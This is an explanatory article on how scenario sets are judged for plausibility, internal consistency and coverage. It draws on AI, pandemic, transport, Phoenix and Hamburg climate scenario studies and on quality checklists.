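# Judging sets of future scenarios: plausibility, internal consistency and coverage

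## What a scenario set is and what it is judged on

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold, written without claiming that it will. Planners usually write several scenarios to publish and use together as a scenario set, such as four futures for a country's energy supply or five for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030. Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 against what happens until then, so the people who commission or read a set need other ways to judge it. They mostly ask whether each scenario is plausible, whether its parts fit together (internal consistency), and how much of the range of relevant futures the set represents (coverage).

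*Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) traces the practice to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. After the Second World War, Kahn thought about strategy by telling stories as if people in the future had written them. In France, Gaston Berger was developing scenarios of desirable futures to guide public policy. The oil company Shell later used surprising scenarios to challenge its corporate strategy.

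### Definitions of "scenario"

Writers in the field have complained since the 1960s that nobody agrees on what the word means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, tested the complaint. They searched a library of books, reports and articles for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are" and found 405 statements. They threw out those that did not define the term, or that only listed what a scenario is not, which left 77 definitions. Then they took the most frequent words, 378 occurrences in all, and sorted them into six groups:

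- the future and its link to the present (100 occurrences)
- events and conditions outside the planner's control (70)
- being possible, plausible and internally consistent (70)
- taking the form of a description or story (59)
- belonging to a systematically prepared set (57)
- differing from the other scenarios in that set (23)

Spaniol and Rowland conclude that the supposed confusion does not exist, but their evidence shows only that writers share a vocabulary. Two writers can both use "plausible" in a definition and mean different things by it, which a word count will not show. Most of the texts also come from one school, Intuitive Logics, whose members reason about causes in group workshops and treat plausibility as the measure of rigour. Other schools start from probable or preferred futures.

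Still, the count is useful for anyone who has to judge a set. It puts "possible", "plausible" and "consistent" in a single group, although a scenario can have one of these properties and lack another. Words for difference between scenarios are the rarest, at 6 per cent of the total, so people who define the term have said much more about what makes a good scenario than about what makes a good set.

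### Factors, states and the scenario space

To compare scenarios, planners break them down into factors. A factor is an uncertainty on which scenarios differ (many authors say "critical uncertainty" or "descriptor"), and a state is one of the values it can take. Suppose a planner picks three factors with two states each: AI progress is slow or fast, safety effort is weak or strong, and relations between the major powers tend toward rivalry or agreement. Taking one state for each factor gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which make up the scenario space.

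| Combination | AI progress | Safety effort | International relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | weak | rivalry |
| 2 | slow | weak | agreement |
| 3 | slow | strong | rivalry |
| 4 | slow | strong | agreement |
| 5 | fast | weak | rivalry |
| 6 | fast | weak | agreement |
| 7 | fast | strong | rivalry |
| 8 | fast | strong | agreement |

A row of this table gives only the outline of a scenario, and many different stories would fit it. To turn combination 5 into a scenario, a writer has to specify who is racing whom, what goes wrong and when, and why nobody stopped it.

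Each additional two-state factor doubles the length of the table. The UK's Government Office for Science first developed its AI scenarios in 2023 using five factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), uses six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, combinations. The office published five scenarios both times.

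Sets stay this small because people have to read and write them. Spaniol and Rowland quote two earlier authors as saying, "If scenarios are too long, no one reads them." The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years, took its team more than a year to write. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that moving the key events by a year, or making them unfold twice as fast, would have required so much rewriting that the team made few such changes. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that with infinite time they would have portrayed a whole range of futures.

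Somebody has to choose which combinations go into the set, and there are many possible sets. Eight combinations allow 70 different sets of four. Thirty-two combinations allow 201,376 sets of five, and 15,625 combinations allow roughly eight billion billion sets of five. Rather than compare them all, planners use screening to remove candidates they judge implausible or inconsistent, then pick from the rest by vote, by algorithm or by intuition. Readers never see the futures dropped at this stage and usually can't tell that they were ever candidates.

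### Possible, plausible, probable, desirable

People who argue about a scenario often confuse different judgements. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, separates them with a diagram like a headlight beam, bright in the middle and fading towards the edge. A future is possible if it might happen given knowledge that people do not yet have; Voros's example is warp drive. It is plausible if it could happen on the present understanding of physical laws and social processes. It is probable if it is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there. Probable futures are a subset of plausible ones, which are a subset of possible ones.

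Desirable futures (Voros says "preferable") are those that someone thinks ought to happen. They can lie anywhere in the beam, since people want both likely and outlandish things. Many readers would call combination 8 in the table above the most desirable and combination 5 the least, but these opinions don't affect which is more probable.

All four are judgements that particular people make at a particular time. Voros's standard example is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which people once dismissed as preposterous. The idea later moved through most of the other categories, and the landing is now history. Anyone who calls a scenario implausible should therefore say who made that judgement and when.

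Scenario planners call a scenario plausible if they judge, without assigning a numerical probability, that there is enough reason to think it could occur. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence to consider the scenario "occurrable", and researchers have since tried to develop practical tests for this.

Probability, by contrast, falls with every added detail. If the three factors in the table are independent and both states of each are equally likely, every row has a chance of one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. If the writer then adds ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. The finished scenario then has a chance of about 1.3 per cent, although no single sentence in it is surprising. Lifland described this trade-off on AXRP. The *AI 2027* team tried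 to be as plausible as they could at the level of detail they wanted, and they wrote one specific set of goals for the AI into the story while giving those goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Calling a long scenario improbable is therefore no criticism of that scenario in particular, because any rival written in equal detail is improbable too.

Choosing the likeliest event at every step doesn't solve the problem either, because the resulting scenario will probably be calmer than what actually happens. In Lifland's example, a drastic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome never includes it, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52 per cent.

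Many planners refuse to use probabilities. Shell's refused in the 1970s and 1980s, arguing that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and that no one can list futures that no one has imagined. The Government Office for Science likewise leaves likelihood out of scope and warns that the real future will mix elements of all five of its scenarios. Other methods require numbers. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) questions the division between plausibility and probability, which the field had accepted for decades. The challenge has some merit, since a person who calls a future implausible has presumably put its chance below some line, even if they never say where the line is. Not saying makes them less accountable, because anyone can score stated probabilities against events afterwards, while futures that were only called plausible are much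 harder to score.

Internal consistency concerns only how the parts of a scenario relate to one another. It is necessary for plausibility but far from sufficient. In one possible scenario, the major powers sign a binding AI treaty next week, every AI company admits inspectors the week after, and safety research triples by the end of the month because the inspectors demand it. Each step supports the next and nothing contradicts anything else, so the scenario is consistent, but it is wildly implausible because governments do not negotiate treaties in a week. Plausible parts can also form an inconsistent scenario. A breakdown of all contact between Washington and Beijing is plausible by itself, and so is a joint inspection body, but a scenario that has both in the same year contradicts itself.

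Stricter versions of the test require the parts to support one another, which makes the results debatable. Combination 6 joins fast progress and weak safety effort to international agreement. These could occur together if governments agreed to share markets and leave the companies alone. A planner who screened the row out as incoherent, as some would, would remove a future that contains no contradiction.

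### Good scenarios, bad set

Suppose a ministry publishes combinations 5, 6, 7 and 8, each as a plausible and consistent story. A reviewer who judges them one at a time finds nothing wrong. But AI progress is fast in all four, so a minister who plans with this set won't have considered what to do if progress stalls after the government has spent the money.

Guivarch and colleagues describe two ways a set can lack diversity. Its scenarios may all be cautious and close together, or the set may be unbalanced, with extreme scenarios in one direction and only mild ones in the others. The second failure is harder to notice because an extreme scenario makes the set look bold. For example, a set with one AI catastrophe and three small variations on the present includes a large change in only one direction.

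Diversity (how far the scenarios differ from one another) does not guarantee coverage either. Combinations 1 and 8 differ on all three factors, so a set of those two is as diverse as a two-scenario set can be. But it leaves out combination 5, the race with weak safeguards that much of the writing on AI risk is about.

Even all eight rows cover only combinations of the three factors, so the table leaves out jobs. The Government Office for Science had a mild form of this problem. Its 2023 scenarios included AI's effect on employment in the factor for how widely people use AI, so they could not cleanly separate heavy use from heavy job losses. When the office revised the set in 2026, it made labour displacement a separate factor.

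### What the set is for

Whether a gap or an unlikely story counts as a fault depends on the set's purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenario studies by the user's question: what will happen, what can happen, or how a given target can be reached. IPBES's *Scenarios*, a guide from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, sorts them by the stage of policymaking they support. Exploratory scenarios help put a problem on the agenda, others help design a response, and retrospective ones help check whether a policy achieved what its designers expected. For AI, four purposes account for most of the published work: exploring, testing a policy, warning and describing a goal.

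Exploratory sets are the most familiar kind. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five core scenarios built mainly on two questions: whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid growth in capability, and whether one actor or many control the technology. Each scenario splits into two endings. Coverage matters most in a set like this. No single scenario has to be likely, but the set is defective if it leaves a large region of the scenario space empty.

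A set for testing policy follows different rules. All five of the Government Office for Science's scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI. This is deliberate, though it would be a glaring error in a forecast. Officials are supposed to add their own policy and see how it fares, which they could not do if the scenarios already included a government response. A set for testing policy can also be less diverse. Guivarch and colleagues point out that when a decision is at stake, the most useful scenarios may be those in which the chosen strategy fails. Three similar scenarios are therefore an excellent test if the policy fails under the conditions they describe, even though they explore little of the range of possible futures.

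*AI 2027* is harder to place. In one of its two endings AI kills almost everyone, and most readers took it as a warning. The authors say their goal is predictive accuracy and deny that they are recommending anything. In a footnote, reproduced in the LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they add that they hope none of it happens. Lifland told AXRP that they included the second, happier ending partly out of worry that a single ending would make the team seem more confident than it was. A warning can leave out the calm futures, but each step in its story must be sound, because readers are meant to act on it. And because the authors call the story their best guess, they come close to claiming that it will happen, so critics can fairly judge it as a forecast too.

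The same group's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a goal in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, from 2030 to 2040. The authors call it a recommendation and say only that it is plausible enough to aim for. Such a scenario should not be faulted because governments will probably not behave this way. It should be faulted if it omits a step between the present and the goal, or if it includes an unwelcome event for realism without marking it as such, because readers may take the event for part of the advice.

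## Checklists of scenario quality: the Scenario Quality Assessment Method

The most direct way to judge scenarios is with a checklist. A reviewer scores the scenarios on criteria such as plausibility and internal consistency, then compares the results. Two reviewers who use the same checklist can see where they disagree, which is hard if one only calls a scenario "convincing" and the other calls it "far-fetched".

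Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, built a checklist for crisis management because they found little research on how to tell whether a scenario is good. They drew criteria from the literature on futures and foresight, arranged them in a framework, and developed the assessment method from that framework. Before using the method on the data of a larger research project, they tried it with scholars and practitioners to measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different people's ratings of the same scenario agree. Testing reliability first matters because, if raters disagree widely, a difference between two scores may reflect who did the rating more than what the scenarios contain.

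Curnin and colleagues build on earlier work by adding creativity, which they combine with critical thinking. This makes sense for crises. Suppose a town that floods every few years writes four scenarios that all resemble the last flood. The scenarios are plausible and free of contradictions, so they would do well on a conventional checklist, but the emergency services have already planned for that flood. The services would learn more from a scenario in which the flood also cuts off the phone network, but a rater who gives no credit for creativity has no reason to prefer it.

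### 213 pandemic scenarios

In *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) applied a checklist to 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic, most of them by consultants. They judged the process by whether affected people took part, whether the writers used a structured, repeatable method, and whether the writers revised the scenarios as events unfolded. They judged the content by whether the writers produced several scenarios, combined political, economic, social and other forces, let powerful people act in their own interest, and spelled out what affected communities could do. Two raters who did not know the hypotheses coded each scenario on 11 characteristics.

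The process often fell short. People with no direct connection to the organisations or communities concerned wrote 77 per cent of the scenarios on their own. Decision-makers from the affected field helped with only 25 of the 213 scenarios, or 12 per cent. Only five organisations returned to their scenarios during the first wave, and one of them, the consultancy PwC, repeated its two scenarios word for word alongside new economic data. However, 55 per cent of the scenarios came at least partly from group work, even though most people could not meet.

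A reader of a single report could not have noticed this pattern. The figures may exaggerate it, since consultancies have more reason than other organisations to publish their scenarios. Crawford and Wright count participation as a mark of quality, so a scenario that a consultant wrote alone loses credit regardless of its content. Participation may well improve scenarios, but showing this would require scoring the process and the results separately and comparing them.

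### Kosow's two criteria

Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, applies only two criteria, traceability and consistency, to scenarios that combine a written story with a computer model, as many environmental studies do. Traceability means that a user can follow how the assumptions led to the finished scenarios. People who did not take part in the work need this to decide whether to use the scenarios. Kosow treats consistency as a substitute for checking a scenario against the facts.

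Traceability means that a user can find out which future developments the scenario builders considered, how they thought these developments would affect one another, how they put each scenario together, and why they chose this set rather than a smaller, larger or different one. Consistency has four levels: within a scenario, across the set, between the written and numerical forms of the same scenario, and between the models behind those forms.

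Kosow applied the criteria to two projects. One team prepared assumptions about Germany in 2030 for a group of environmental models. Another wrote scenarios for Lima's water management in 2040 and combined them with a simulation of the city's water system. Both used cross-impact balance analysis, which calculates whether the parts of a scenario support one another. Kosow observed the work, read the documents and drew on 32 interviews, then gave her own scores from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest).

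| Criterion | Germany 2030 | Lima 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceability** | | |
| Assumed developments | 5 | 5 |
| Assumed links between developments | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts |
| Make-up of each scenario | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for the project's method experts |
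| Choice of the set | 3, experts only | 1, the project's experts only |
| **Consistency** | | |
| Within each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Across the set | 6 | 4 |
| Between stories and numbers | does not apply | 4 |
| Between the underlying models | not compared | 2 |

Most people could find out what the teams had assumed, but only those who knew the method could follow how the teams had used those assumptions. The choice of the Lima set has the lowest score in the table. People outside the project had almost no way to find out why it had these four scenarios.

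The high scores for internal consistency are less impressive than they look, because Kosow used the definition of consistency from cross-impact balance analysis, the method the teams had used to build the scenarios. A team that applies the method correctly will therefore get a high score almost automatically. The low score for the underlying models is more informative, because Kosow was comparing stories and a simulation that the Lima team had developed separately. The two roughly matched on the surface, but they were based on different ideas about how the water system works.

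### Choosing someone else's scenarios

Writing scenarios takes time and money, so many organisations would rather use an existing set. Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, wrote a checklist for designers in this position. They took 11 criteria from the literature and added 13 from six interviews and a workshop. The criteria cover how the scenarios were made and their general attributes, content and presentation. Some are very practical, such as whether the set has information about the user's industry, whether the user can adapt it to a particular place, and whether it offers both a story and numbers.

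In the workshop, six academics split into two groups, one playing a local authority and the other a ride-hailing company. Each group ranked four published sets of transport scenarios by how useful they would be.

| Rank | Local authority | Ride-hailing company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delhi in 2030 | Carbone4 |
| 2 | French government | Delhi in 2030 |
| 3 | Carbone4 | Futura Mobility |
| 4 | Futura Mobility | French government |

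Of the six possible pairs among the four sets, the two groups agreed on which set was better in three and disagreed on three, which is the average result for two random rankings. Two small groups of academics playing roles cannot establish much, but their reasons were sensible. The group playing the local authority cared about whether it could adapt the scenarios to its area. The group playing the company wanted technical detail and a wide range of topics, and saw no use in sets that left out ride-hailing.

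Gall and colleagues also tried the checklist, playing the role of a company testing a self-driving shuttle service. They concluded that users may have to combine several sets, because few sets suit everyone. This makes an overall quality score less attractive. If a set is excellent for a transport ministry but useless to a taxi company, an average of their opinions won't help either of them.

### One scenario, the set or the process

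The lists mix criteria for individual scenarios, for the whole set, and for how the authors worked. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami (2025) scored scenarios about migration on completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency, almost all of which apply to individual scenarios. The table below sorts these criteria and the main ones from the other lists.

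| List | One scenario | The set | The process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosow | internal consistency; match between story and numbers | consistency across scenarios; match between underlying models | traceability of assumptions, links, make-up and choice of set |
| Crawford and Wright | range of forces; self-interested actors; implications for action | more than one scenario | affected people take part; repeatable method; revision |
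| Gall and colleagues (examples) | plausibility; relevant content; story and numbers | number of scenarios | people from different backgrounds take part |
| Önkal and Dhami | completeness; plausibility; relevance; coherence | | transparency |

The column for the set has few entries, and they mostly concern size and fit. Crawford and Wright want more than two scenarios, because two easily become a good future and a bad one. Gall and colleagues' interviewees mostly worked with three to five, and warned that too many cause "cognitive overload". Kosow checks whether the scenarios are alternatives within the same range of futures. None of these checks ensures that the set includes the most important future.

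Kosow's question about why the authors chose this set comes closest to addressing coverage, but it concerns only whether a user can find out the reason. A set chosen because the director liked it would be traceable if the authors said so. Gall and colleagues mention two older criteria that do bear on coverage, distinctness and the definition of range.

For example, Carbone4's transport set has two scenarios, one in which people consume less and one that relies on new technology. France stays within its carbon budget in both. The group playing the company ranked this set first. A company that used only this set would have no scenario in which France exceeds its carbon budget, even though exceeding it could change fuel prices, regulation and demand for the company's services.

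Averaging the scores can even favour a set with poorer coverage. Suppose a reviewer scores each scenario out of 6. Three near-copies of an excellent scenario average 6, while a set with two excellent scenarios and a rougher one scored at 3 averages 5. The near-copies get the higher average even if the rougher scenario is the only one about a future that nobody had prepared for. Önkal and Dhami found that quality differed between best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios, so this could easily happen in practice. Planners who dropped the lowest-scoring type could remove one end of the range.

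### Do raters agree?

For a checklist to be worth using, different people have to get similar results from it. The trial by Curnin and colleagues is important for this reason, but agreement is easy to overestimate. Suppose two raters each pass 16 of 20 scenarios, and their verdicts match on 16 of them. That is 80 per cent agreement, which sounds good. But if each had passed scenarios at random at the same rate, both would have passed a scenario 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and both would have failed it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. They would have agreed on 68 per cent by chance. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

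(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

By this measure, the raters achieved only a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The problem is worst when nearly every scenario passes, which is likely with published sets because their authors have already removed the obvious failures.

The other lists provide little evidence on agreement. Crawford and Wright had their two raters work separately, then meet for several rounds of revision until they agreed on everything. This is a reasonable way to clean data, but the final consensus does not show how often the raters agreed before they talked. They also had to settle what counted as a scenario. The total fell from 216 to 213 because they decided that one publication's three apparent scenarios were one continuous story, and that another publisher had written three scenarios rather than four. Many of their other questions were factual,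 such as whether the authors had revisited a scenario. I expect less agreement on plausibility, which people judge against their own picture of how the world works.

Kosow scored the projects herself. Two informants checked each case report, but this is weaker than having a second person score the projects independently. The two groups that ranked the transport scenarios were judging usefulness to different organisations, so their disagreement is not evidence that the checklist is unreliable.

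Some checks on numerical scenarios depend much less on opinion. For example, the IAM Consortium, an association of research teams that model energy, the economy and the climate, flags scenarios whose figures for years up to 2025 do not match reported data. The same check is not possible for a story about trust between governments in 2035.

Even strong agreement among raters would not show that they were right. People with the same training can overlook the same problems, and crisis managers who agree with each other about an earthquake scenario might disagree with economists about one in which AI causes mass unemployment.

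### Criteria that conflict

The best-documented conflict is between creativity and structure. Researchers who want to feed workshop scenarios into a computer model need structured output from participants. *Structure in creativity* compared nine cases across Europe, using participants' impressions and the stories they wrote. It reports that structuring tools can make the results less creative, though the effect seems to vary by tool. Planners using a method that rewards both creativity and critical thinking, like that of Curnin and colleagues, therefore cannot always avoid a trade-off.

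In Lima, consistency conflicted with participants' support. Near the end of the project, the team gave up the calculated structure of one of its four scenarios so that the group involved would keep backing the set. This lowered the consistency scores but may still have been the right decision, since even a consistent set is unlikely to influence anyone if its own participants reject it.

Making scenarios more consistent can also make them harder to trace. Cross-impact balance analysis records its assumptions in a table, which should help outsiders, but many people find the calculation hard to understand. Kosow reports that the assumed links between developments were no longer visible once the teams turned their results into stories and numbers. A simpler method, such as a group discussion with good notes, might produce less consistent scenarios that more people can follow.

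Consistency across the set can also conflict with coverage, though this is less obvious. Part of Kosow's test is whether all the scenarios assume the same relationship between two developments. Suppose strict regulation speeds up AI adoption in one scenario, because customers trust regulated products, and slows it in another, because companies wait for permits. The set fails this part of the test. But nobody knows which effect will be stronger, and a set that assumed only one of them would hide an important uncertainty. Kosow acknowledges that scenario builders may have very good reasons to accept inconsistencies.

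Because of these conflicts, a set's overall score depends on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose set A scores 6 for consistency and 2 for creativity, and set B scores 3 and 4. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. If creativity counts double, B has the higher average, 3.67 to 3.33. The right weighting depends on what the set is for, so it is better to report the scores separately.

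### Does a high score predict usefulness?

There is some evidence that scenarios help people make decisions. In a quasi-experiment, engineers from a manufacturing company and university students weighed the environmental and financial sides of a new technology, some with scenarios and some without. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* reports small improvements in six of seven decision-making practices, as measured by a questionnaire. This supports using scenarios but not any checklist, because the study compared having scenarios with having none.

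None of the studies described here tests whether people decide better with high-scoring scenarios than with low-scoring ones. Crawford and Wright could not find out what effect the pandemic scenarios had on their audiences. Gall and colleagues assume that more suitable scenarios help designers more, and say that larger studies would have to test this. Kosow expects traceability and consistency to help outside users decide whether and how to use scenarios, but does not expect them to be enough. The people she interviewed had mostly not thought in terms of either criterion, so they may have judged the scenarios on other grounds.

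Even plausibility, which appears on almost every list, has less support than its popularity suggests. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, calls it a widespread assumption that plausibility makes scenarios effective. Gall and colleagues cite that work for the claim that people make more use of scenarios they find plausible. But a scenario can be widely used because it confirms what its readers already believe, and such a scenario may leave them worse prepared.

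A direct test would give similar teams the same decision, with either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of scenarios, and then compare how well their plans held up in situations that none of the sets described. This is hard to do in real organisations. Gall and colleagues point out that many other things influence a decision over the years a scenario covers, that consultants often keep their work confidential, and that participants may have left before the results are known.

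## Testing plausibility against evidence: the Hamburg climate assessment

A rater who scores a scenario's plausibility at 4 out of 6 usually can't show anyone where the 4 came from. The judgement becomes easier to check if the rater has to produce evidence, such as a case where something similar has already happened. Wiek, Keeler, Schweizer and Lang built a test on this idea in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, which Keeler (2014), in *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge*, reprints in full. They ask for enough evidence that a scenario could occur, and they accept three kinds:

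- It has happened before. South Phoenix, in Arizona, had lush gardens in the late 1800s, so a future Phoenix with lush gardens has a precedent.
- It is happening somewhere else. Some Dutch cities that used to depend on cars now have a cycling culture, which makes the same change more plausible in similar American cities.
- Someone has shown that it can work, for example with a prototype.

A precedent is stronger if conditions then or there resemble those in the scenario. Wiek and colleagues therefore rank the evidence on six levels, from weakest to strongest:

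1. Theory or early warning signs suggest that it could happen.
2. It happened in the past, under different conditions.
3. It happens elsewhere today, under different conditions.
4. It happens elsewhere today, under similar conditions.
5. It happened in the same place in the past, under similar conditions.
6. It is already happening in the same place, so the scenario only extends a trend.

Prototypes have no level of their own, although they are one of the three kinds of evidence.

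To judge a whole scenario, the assessor finds the level of each state in it. The scenario is implausible if any state falls below level 1 or if its parts contradict one another. A scenario about a particular place should have most of its states at level 4 or above, and a "highly plausible" one should have a majority at level 6.

### Phoenix in 2050

Wiek and colleagues tried the test on *Phoenix Overwhelmed*, one of three scenarios that researchers wrote to inform the city's general plan. In this scenario, living conditions in Phoenix have become much worse by 2050. It combines the states of 18 factors, from schooling to landfill. One state is a rise of 3 to 5 degrees Fahrenheit in the extra heat that the city traps. This extends a trend observed since the 1970s, so it reaches level 6. Another is that the city government makes sustainability a high priority. Phoenix had not done so, but comparable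 cities such as Denver and Austin had, which puts this state at level 4.

All 18 states reached at least level 4 and half of them reached level 6, so Wiek and colleagues call the scenario highly plausible. Strictly, it just misses their threshold, because half is not a majority. Two of the four assessors had also worked on the project that produced the scenario. An outside assessor might have been less willing to accept that Denver's conditions are similar to those in Phoenix.

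The project team had taken most of its material from existing studies of the region's future, expecting this to make the scenarios plausible. When tested, however, several of the states the team had considered turned out to have only weak evidence behind them.

A high score does not make the scenario likely, since any of its 18 details could turn out wrong. Wiek and colleagues accept this because they want planners to prepare for more than the most likely futures. They cite Hosni Mubarak's fall from power in Egypt in 2011, which was improbable beforehand but had precedents in comparable circumstances. They also cite Superstorm Sandy, which hit the American East Coast in 2012. Forecasts gave officials a few days' notice of where it would strike, but after Hurricane Katrina the emergency agency FEMA had already begun working through improbable disasters with local governments and businesses.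 Wiek and colleagues credit this work for the swift response, though they do not compare FEMA with an agency that skipped it.

Critics doubt that plausibility and probability are separate ideas. Morgan and Keith, whom the article quotes, could find no sensible meaning for "plausible" except a judgement of relative probability. The six levels partly answer this objection, since an assessor can look for a precedent without estimating probabilities, but a planner still has to choose a cutoff.

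### Ten drivers of decarbonisation

Precedents are less help with a change that no society has made, such as ending the world's net carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers at the University of Hamburg therefore study the social processes that push the world toward or away from such a future. Their research cluster, Climate, Climatic Change, and Society (CLICCS), has published three editions of its assessment. The first, the *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* (2021), assessed whether it is plausible that the world will reach deep decarbonisation by 2050. Deep decarbonisation here means net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, with active removal from the atmosphere offsetting any that remain.

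The Hamburg researchers chose ten social drivers from the research literature and their own expert judgement. For each driver, they examine its history, its current direction and the conditions that help or hinder it. They also track the resources it produces for use elsewhere. For example, lawyers can cite a decision from a UN climate conference in court, so progress in diplomacy can strengthen litigation. The table gives the findings of *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2024* (Engels, Marotzke and colleagues, 2024). "Partial" means that a driver supports decarbonisation, but not fast or strongly enough to reach net zero by 2050.

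| Driver | Support in 2024 | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN climate governance | partial | countries agreed for the first time to call for a transition away from fossil fuels, but the driver has weakened slightly |
| Transnational cooperation | partial | more initiatives, no change of direction |
| Climate-related regulation | partial | new EU rules, but still a large gap between plans and practice |
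| Climate activism | partial | protests keep up the pressure, while states increasingly criminalise them |
| Climate litigation | partial | cases in more countries, and a growing backlash, especially in the US |
| Knowledge production | partial | scientific reports address policy problems, while others spread disinformation |
| Media | unclear | new technology widens access but may also spread disinformation |
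| Corporate responses | against | more companies set targets, but few results follow |
| Fossil-fuel divestment | against | investors rarely carry out their announcements, and money flows into new fossil-fuel projects |
| Consumption trends | against | no structural change |

None of the ten supports deep decarbonisation by 2050, so Engels and colleagues conclude that it is not plausible. They had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and 2023.

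The assessment has no formula for combining the drivers, and CLICCS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls the result a "conjecture". Because none of the drivers support the goal, a majority vote and most weighted averages would give the same answer. The lack of a formula would matter much more if five drivers supported the goal and five opposed it, because someone would have to decide whether, say, regulation outweighs consumption. The verdict could still be wrong if several partly supportive drivers reinforced one another until their joint effect was much larger. Engels and colleagues looked for this in 2024 and found more links between drivers and more tools for climate action, such as court precedents and net-zero standards, but no decisive shift.

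The later carbon dioxide emissions start to fall, the faster they must fall to reach net zero by 2050. A straight-line decline from 2022 would require a yearly cut of 1/28 of the 2022 level, or about 3.6 per cent. Total greenhouse gas emissions rose by 1.2 per cent from 2021 to 2022. If the decline began only in 2030, the yearly cut would have to be 1/20 of the starting level, or 5 per cent. A driver of decarbonization that stays equally strong therefore contributes less and less to meeting the 2050 goal as time passes.

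CLICCS's *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2023* also assesses the Paris Agreement temperature goals and judges it not plausible that the world will limit warming to 1.5°C. Staying well below 2°C can become plausible if governments and others raise their ambitions, carry out their plans and fill gaps in knowledge. The team found that physical processes, including thawing permafrost and the dieback of the Amazon forest, could moderately reduce the chances of meeting the goals, but that social change mattered more.

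A newer study from the same cluster covers only Germany. According to Janssen (2025) in *Climate Action*, the study assessed seven social processes and found politics, business and society pulling back in many areas. It concluded that it is hardly realistic to expect Germany to become climate-neutral on schedule.

### Two meanings of "not plausible"

The Hamburg researchers changed their definition of plausibility between 2021 and 2024, so their verdicts from those years use the same words but rest on slightly different tests. In 2021 CLICCS called a future plausible if its researchers expected it to happen "with appreciable probability". By 2024, Engels and colleagues no longer thought they could estimate the probability of deep decarbonisation, because social change over decades is too complex and uncertain. They now compare a theory of how such change happens with the available evidence,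 and judge whether the world is moving toward that future. They still use appreciable probability where experts can agree on the odds, as with some physical processes.

Both versions are stricter than the test that Wiek and colleagues proposed. CLICCS's public page on the *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook* explains "not plausible" as "can't be realistically expected". Wiek and colleagues only ask whether something could occur, and theoretical support is enough to meet their minimum. Net zero by 2050 would almost certainly meet it, since researchers have worked out technical routes to that goal. So the same future is plausible under their test but not under Hamburg's, even when people agree on the facts.

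The Hamburg verdict is a good reason not to build a budget on net zero by 2050, but a poor reason to leave that future out of a scenario set. Suppose an energy ministry reads that net zero by 2050 is not plausible and drops it from its set of four scenarios. If governments then tighten their policies, the ministry has no plan for a world that buys far less oil and gas.

### Plausibility as agreement

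Other researchers treat plausibility as something people work out together when they discuss a scenario. The two approaches share some history. Cynthia Selin and Arnim Wiek jointly led a 2009 meeting on plausibility, according to *Plausibility Project Workshop*, a page from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University. Definitions discussed there ranged from "having intuitive logic" to a position in the tail of a probability distribution.

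*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin 2014) describes NanoFutures, a project on the social effects of nanotechnology. The team developed visions of the future, asked the public which they preferred, and used the answers to refine them. For a product that does not exist yet, there may be no city or decade to serve as a precedent, so chemists, lawyers and future customers have to agree on what they find believable. But public preferences are evidence of what people want. Revising scenarios to match them will make the scenarios more desirable, and the team may not notice if they also become less plausible.

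Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, distinguishes two uses of plausibility. It can limit a set by giving planners a reason to reject a scenario, or it can help people think ahead. For example, in a group discussing a medical implant that reports on its owner's health, a doctor might say patients would never accept it, and a patient might reply that she already wears a watch that does much the same. Even if they never agree, the discussion reveals the doctor's assumption, which a score of 3 out of 6 would have left hidden.

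The best argument for relying on discussion is that someone always has to interpret the evidence. Someone must decide whether Phoenix is similar enough to a Dutch city, and residents who walk there in July may know more about this than a visiting researcher. Residents' agreement also affects what happens to the scenarios afterwards. Keeler warns that researchers who leave residents out can overlook local effects and make people angry, as Greenpeace's climate scenarios did in Spain.

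Whether a group agrees that a scenario is plausible depends on who is in the group. If a company's whole plan relies on growth, its managers may easily agree that a slump is implausible. Evidence gives a lone dissenter something to point to. One reason Wiek and colleagues give for their test is that it lets planners argue that an improbable scenario deserves attention, even if the decision-makers would rather ignore it.

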